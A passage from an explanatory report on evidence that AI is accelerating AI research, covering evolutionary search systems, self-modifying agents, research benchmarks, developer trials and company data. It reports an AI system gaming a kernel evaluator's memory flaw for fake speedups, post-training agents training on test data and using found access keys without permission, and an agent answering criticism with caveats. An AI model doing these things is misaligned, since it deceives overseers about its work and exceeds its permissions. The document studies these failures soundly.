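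Other developers have copied the search loop without much trouble. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three similar open-source systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a fourth, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems and performed well for its cost with open-weight models, which anyone can download. This supports the sceptics' claim that the know-how is widespread. But anyone can score these test problems, whereas searching for a better Gemini kernel requires TPUs and realistic data from Gemini's training.

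AlphaEvolve also complicates the sceptics' premise about narrow tools. Its search loop is ordinary software, but its proposals come from general-purpose models. A government could impose legal obligations on the companies that supply these models, an option it does not have with simulated annealing. Open-weight models would make such obligations less effective.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

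Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs that people give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for today's AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

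The search began with one simple coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The system used the agent's test logs to propose a new feature, and the agent then wrote the feature into its own code. The new version attempted a set of programming tasks and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Useful changes included replacing specific text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

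The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon levelled off. This is the paper's best evidence that agents that became better at coding also became better at improving agents. The changes also helped other models. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

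Selection inflated some of the scores. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full set. More fundamentally, the experiment improved only the software around a fixed language model, whose abilities limit how far the process can go. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work. The agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

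Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents instead of single agents.

### Speedups from a faulty test

In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company that took part in the Darwin Gödel Machine project, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. The company said its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for AI programming. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders could not reproduce the speedups. Clark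 (2025), in *Import AI 401*, recounts that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluator's use of memory to avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana admitted the problem.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel that does no work, and therefore runs very fast, can pass a test of this kind. The evaluator first computes the right answer with trusted code. If the new kernel is then given the same memory for its output, it can leave the old answer there, and the evaluator accepts it.

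Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reports that loopholes in the original KernelBench allowed fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces stricter tests. Other researchers now treat the old results with caution. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screened the fastest entries in Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels and rejected those that gamed the test before comparing the archive with its own kernels.

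Google had avoided much of this risk by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. The tiling rule affected only how the kernel divided its work, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong. Borg's new rule likewise ranked only machines that could run a given job. When AlphaEvolve edited the attention code itself, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

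### Which evaluators work

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a search can trust them:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, do not accept false proofs.
2. Tests that run the code are reliable but incomplete, because a faulty program can pass.
3. Learned judges are only as good as their own understanding.
4. A model's own confidence, or the consistency of its answers, is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

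FunSearch and AlphaEvolve belong near the top. Chen and colleagues describe the link between strong evaluators and successful self-improvement as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The link may partly reflect where researchers have looked, since the survey also suggests that researchers prefer problems with evaluators that take few resources to run, because experiments on them are quick and easy to publish.

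One experiment in the survey tested the bottom of the ranking. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round restored progress.

The most autonomous system in the survey, A-Evolve-Training, ran the post-training (the further training that follows the main run) of a model with 30 billion parameters. Over several weeks, it chose data, started training runs and decided which changes to keep, all without human review. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, placing eighth out of roughly 4,000, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. Partway through, its internal evaluator began to fail, and candidates reached record scores on it without doing better on the external measure. The system then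 treated such scores as evidence against a candidate. It could do this because it had a second measure for comparison, and people had chosen the objective and the range of options.

### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

A discovery in October 2026 had the strongest kind of evaluator. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether any assignment of true or false values to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Some algorithms were already faster than trying them all, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*δn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *δ* above zero.

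OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The notation *o*(*n*) means the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support, though P versus NP remains open.

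This was a major discovery, but it did not make any AI system better. The theorem concerns how running time grows for arbitrarily large problems. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that needed 2^(100*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would be faster than trying every assignment only for problems with more than 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Even a practical algorithm would help AI development only where solving 3-SAT takes up much of the time, and training a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. The tiling rule for Gemini did shorten a training run, though it was far less impressive as mathematics.

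The result makes it more plausible that AI will find better training algorithms. However, a proof checker cannot establish that a new training method will produce a more capable model. Someone has to train models and measure them, which is slower and gives less certain answers.

### Whether discoveries have become more frequent

If these searches were greatly speeding up algorithm design, public records of algorithmic progress should show it. In August 2026, METR published an analysis of many such records that looked for faster progress from about January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some errors probably remain.

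The discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. The cURL project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, reported 36 vulnerabilities by late June, compared with nine in all of 2025. METR thought an acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure, and counted three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped solve during the year. The case for an acceleration in mathematics grew stronger in November, when an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

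For optimisation, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series:

- The time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard had fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions attributed to AI made up a fairly small share of this.
- Hiverge's AI system cut the record for training the image classifier by about 23%, which was not unusual by past standards.
- The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster.
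- Progress had not sped up on two measures of mixed-integer programming, a method for planning and scheduling problems.
- The record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia had not moved since October 2023.
- Every improvement to the best proven growth rate for matrix multiplication came from a human proof.

METR calls this result "somewhat of a puzzle", because in January 2026 one research team had reported new records on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. Perhaps people spend far more money on using AI to find vulnerabilities, or current models are better at that work. Several of the series are also mature competitions in which large gains were already rare.

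Secrecy could explain part of it. A company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason not to publish it, and METR thinks such hidden discoveries are quite plausible. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models, which could hold back outsiders without affecting its own researchers. The public series are therefore good evidence that open optimisation work has not sped up dramatically, but weak evidence about the pace inside the leading companies.

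## Benchmarks and randomised trials of AI in research work

A controlled test, unlike Google's reports on AlphaEvolve, counts failures as well as successes and compares the AI with a baseline, such as human experts attempting the same task. Researchers have used two designs. A benchmark gives agents a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. A trial with people measures how much access to AI speeds up or slows down their work.

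### RE-Bench and PaperBench

METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at AI research engineering. Wijk, Lin and colleagues built seven tasks, including making a training script run faster, writing a fast GPU kernel and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. A program scored each result. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, 24% of which matched or beat a strong solution the researchers had prepared.

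When both had two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested code quickly but gained little from extra time, while the experts kept improving their solutions.

OpenAI's PaperBench showed a similar crossover in 2025. Starace and colleagues asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. A language model graded the work against 8,316 small requirements, so the scores are less certain than RE-Bench's. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 model was ahead for the first day, but people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for o1.

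These results describe models that are now about two years old. Agents have since improved quickly on a third early benchmark, MLE-Bench, which consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. When the benchmark launched in 2024, the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions, and by February 2026 the figure was 64.4%, according to the web summary *AI R&D Automation*.

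### Agents that train models

In the newest benchmarks, the agent has to produce a better model, which is closer to the work of an AI company. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out post-training. Each agent received a small base model of up to four billion parameters, a target test in a subject such as mathematics or coding, internet access, and ten hours on one GPU, but no starter code or training data. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model.

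In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the coding ability of Google's Gemma-3-4B. It found a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove any test questions. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time, so it cut the data to 20,000 and tried again. It also tracked down a missing configuration file that had stopped the new model from loading. After a little over nine hours, the model's score had risen from zero to 37.3%, and the agent's language-model calls had cost $4.62.

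The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all models and tests. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their makers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. Agents were improving quickly. A Claude model released five months before Opus 4.6 had scored 9.9%. However, the base models reached 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' improvement over the base models may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

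AI agents sometimes beat a model's own developer at training it for a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at function calling (writing correct commands to other software), while Google's own version scored 67%. The comparison favours the agent because Google trained its version for many skills at once. The agent was also unreliable, averaging only 30.8% on this test across the four base models.

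Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for broken rules and gave offending runs the base model's score. A company that let such agents adopt their own changes would need equally good checks, on tasks where cheating may be harder to define.

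By October 2026, agents had post-trained a base model to match its maker's general-purpose version. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of four agents that worked on the base model Qwen3-4B for 104 hours, using public data. Their model equalled or beat the official version on average over several subjects. This result is much stronger than PostTrainBench's, but the agents had ten times as long, along with efficient starter code and tools that made the engineering easier, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better agents. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, likewise gave their agent written workflows and rules drawn from human experience, because they regard post-training as more than a coding problem.

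The GPU for one PostTrainBench run costs about $30, so a rule against using agents to post-train small models would be nearly impossible to enforce. However, the best agents in early 2026 depended on models that only a few companies supplied, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored just 10.3%. Post-training a small model that has an official version to compare against is also much easier than post-training a new frontier model.

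In another test, which Anthropic uses, the agent has to speed up the code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. *AI R&D Automation* reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast in April 2026, while a person takes four to eight hours to make it about four times as fast. The comparison with a person is more informative than the factor of 52, because slow starting code makes any speedup look large.

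### METR's time horizon

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a common scale, the time horizon, which rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

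*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P* is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

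Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

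The 50% horizon doubled between the last two models, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% horizon is more useful for deciding which tasks to give a model without reviewing its work.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved most of the long software tasks at least some of the time, which leaves little evidence of where its success rate falls. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

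The statistical method also matters more near the top of the range. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

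The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their values. METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at 196 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would also distort the trend.

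In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An eight-hour task needs an expert for a day, but a task of several months would need one for several months, and newer models would be out by then.

Nearly all of METR's tasks are also self-contained and have a clear measure of success, while real work is messier. Longer tasks would not remove this weakness. METR's *Notes* include a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates derived from METR's scale with OpenAI's figures for its own research work and finds the estimates 33 times too long at 80%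 success.

### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that no program could score. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles its training data. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, GPU time, web access and $3,000 of language-model calls. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

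Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agent did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the design, it added caveats instead of fixing the problem. Both runs ended with more than half the money for language-model calls unspent.

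The agents in RE-Bench had also gained little from extra time. Those in *Athanor* made good use of more than four days, but they had a score to improve. In the open-ended task, the agent had to judge whether another day's work was worthwhile.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result reflects what was available in mid-2026.

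Blind peer review would avoid the graders' bias, and AI-written papers have passed it. One of three papers by The AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and a major language-research conference accepted a paper by Zochi, from the company Intology. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

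METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results agree with those of Kirgis and colleagues, a separate team that used different tasks.

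One experiment suggests that training can improve part of this judgement. Wen and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of research ideas from published papers, such as two ways to get past a model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better on standard tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs from papers published after the model's training data ended. On a smaller set of questions about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while a group of 25 experts scored 48.9%, which is no better than chance. OpenAI's o3 model, which had no special training for the task, also did no better than chance.

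The experiment weakens Salvaggio's argument that gains on checkable tasks are poor evidence of research judgement, because Wen and colleagues used published results to check one kind of judgement automatically. A company with records of thousands of its own experiments could train a model the same way. But the system only had to choose between two ideas that people had already thought worth testing. It did not have to come up with an idea, decide which question mattered or notice that a project had failed.

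### METR's trials with software developers

An agent that does well alone may still not make people faster, because they have to explain the task and check the result. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers, who had worked for an average of five years on the open-source projects in the study. Becker, Rush and colleagues report that the developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. Most who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

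Tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so each developer worked both ways, and differences in skill between developers could not explain the result. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their projects very well, and they accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions.

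The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far better. The mistaken beliefs are still useful evidence, because they show that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI is making them faster or slower. Surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them could contain the same error.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Its February 2026 update estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to join or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

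If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and all the tasks take equally long without AI, the true saving is 25%. But if the developer withholds from the trial all the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will measure no saving. As AI improves, more people will refuse to work without it, and the tasks that remain in trials will become less typical.

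Many developers had also started to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task a poor measure of productivity. Someone who needs an hour per task without AI might give three tasks to three agents and finish them all after two hours. Each task then appears to take twice as long, although the developer completes 50% more work per hour. METR now considers this form of the trial unreliable and is looking for alternatives, such as analysing records of coding agents' actions.

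A trial of this kind would provide little evidence about AI research even if everyone followed the rules. The developers chose the tasks before randomisation, so AI could not affect which projects they took on, and maintaining open-source software does not involve waiting days for a training run. To measure the effect on research, a company would have to randomise something larger than a task, such as a whole project or a team's access to AI for several months. Chan and colleagues recommend comparisons of people and AI as one way to track automation, but warn that they take significantly more effort than benchmarks or staff surveys.

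## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies have data that benchmarks and outside trials cannot provide, including who wrote each piece of code, how often staff hand work to agents, and how much each unreleased model improves on the one before. Anthropic has published more of this data than its rivals, and from August to October 2026 it also let METR examine data it keeps private.

### Code and agent use

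The easiest thing to measure is the share of code that AI writes, which is more than 80% at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% of new code across all of Google. Google DeepMind does not seem to have published its own figure.

These shares are a poor measure of speed. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week, and now Claude writes 800 and people write 200. AI's share is 80%, but the team still produces 1,000 lines a week.

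Output per person is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per person per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. The increase was only 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise overstates the gain in productivity.

OpenAI has reported an elevenfold rise in agent workdays per researcher. The metric measures how much work agents do, so it rises whenever researchers run more agents at once, even if they don't use the results.

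### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure automation task by task. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

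The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index:

1. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 task types, 378 of which are at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each type of task and how much AI contributes.
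4. A separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

The direction of change is believable, but the 26% figure is less certain than it seems. Claude did most of the rating, and models are among the less reliable judges. A second copy of Claude may also miss the same errors as the first.

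The scale also has discrete levels, so gradual progress can look sudden. If many kinds of task were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have raised a large share of them to AL4. A sample of July's tasks may also include many small jobs that staff took on only because AI had made them easy.

### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and Claude, not a second person, checked his mathematics. His simplest model is

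*U* = *M*^*β*

where *U* is the uplift, *M* is the growth in code, and *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time on it, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that AI gives no help with the other half, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues.

The answer might seem to depend on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. In the extreme case the two go together like left and right shoes. Extra code would then be useless without an equal increase in everything else, and Amdahl's law would limit the uplift to 2. But code output could not have more than doubled in that case either, so the eightfold rise counts against it. For less extreme cases, Kwa's model gives these results:

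| Can code replace other work? | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor replacement for researchers' other work, they spend the time they save on that other work, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, they spend nearly all day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift is similar either way, partly by luck, because the two effects almost cancel when output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

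The model assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is its weak point. In METR's first trial with software developers, those who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines in their finished changes. Kwa divides the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83, which reduces it to about 4.4. With that figure, a version of his model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

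Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics just to check one result. Some people may write more code because it has become more fun. After accounting for these doubts, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

That still isn't the speed-up in AI progress, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety:

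speed of progress = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.5 makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. So producing eight times as much code is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's rate of progress and was helping more with engineering than with research judgement.

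### What staff say about their own productivity

Companies have also asked their staff how much AI helps. According to the forum user wunan, an early Anthropic survey of heavy users found a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. By March 2026, the median in Anthropic's survey was 4.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true uplift of 4 would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI tools and its technical staff did everything four times as fast instead, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood considers this very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55. A programmer who finishes most coding tasks in a quarter of the time might honestly answer "four" even if half the working day is as slow as ever.

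METR (2026) found more basic faults in a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence in its February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, but agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

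Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was only between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question (METR, 2026). The two measures can differ because someone who builds a chart in ten minutes instead of a day works much faster, but gains little if the chart was never worth a day's work.

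On one question, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR has tentative reasons to think that even these answers are too high, and its first trial with developers showed that such impressions can be badly wrong. Still, a steady rise in answers to an unchanged question is some evidence of a trend, even if every answer is inflated.

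### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more direct attempt to measure the pace of progress, and the most thorough outside study of it so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

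The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released and the dates when most employees gained access to them. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try those models itself.

The main calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

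This interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. When METR changed its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

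Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. The newer internal models make that reading harder to defend. Outsiders who track only public releases may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

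Most of the team concluded from all the public and private evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where a test can grade the result. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did much worse at open-ended research, and METR does not know how far the gains extend to it. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure.

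### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now moving twice as fast as before, then without AI's help it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast, and AI adds the other 0.8.

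The interviews show how hard it is to judge AI's share of the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and METR believes other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

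The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it began to benefit from training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's rate had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way, while Anthropic's did not rise that year. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because the agents of the time were too weak.

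This fits the timing well and is consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI mattered at first, but it doesn't explain why METR thinks AI has since become the main cause. METR may have good reasons, but Anthropic redacted them, so an outside reader cannot tell which explanation is better. More data would help, because a new training method would probably raise the pace once and then leave it steady, while help from AI should grow as the models get better. Whether the acceleration could then cause further acceleration is a question for economic models.

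Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts METR's conclusion and asks how much AI must be helping researchers to produce it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve both because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, researchers must contribute three units, or three times as much as before. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
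2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays the same, finding methods three times as fast requires nine times the labour. The whole range is about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings her estimate to about 10.

An uplift of 10 is equivalent to each researcher having ten days for every calendar day. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Given the poor record of such self-reports, the agreement with Cotra's figure may be a coincidence.

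Her figure is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's 2.5 and Redwood's 1.55. Both describe earlier months, and models have improved since, but a rise to 10 by October would be extraordinary. Kwa's estimate covers only AI's help with coding. If AI also made other work just 1.3 times as fast, his basic figure of 2.8 would rise to 3.2, still far short of 10.

More likely, at least one assumption behind Cotra's figure is wrong. Benchmark scores may exaggerate the acceleration, AI may account for less of it, or labour may matter more relative to compute than she assumes. METR's result is still a reason to raise the lower estimates. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

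So far, most of the gain seems to come from people doing research faster with AI's help. None of these figures shows AI improving AI without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

### Redacted evidence and conflicting interests

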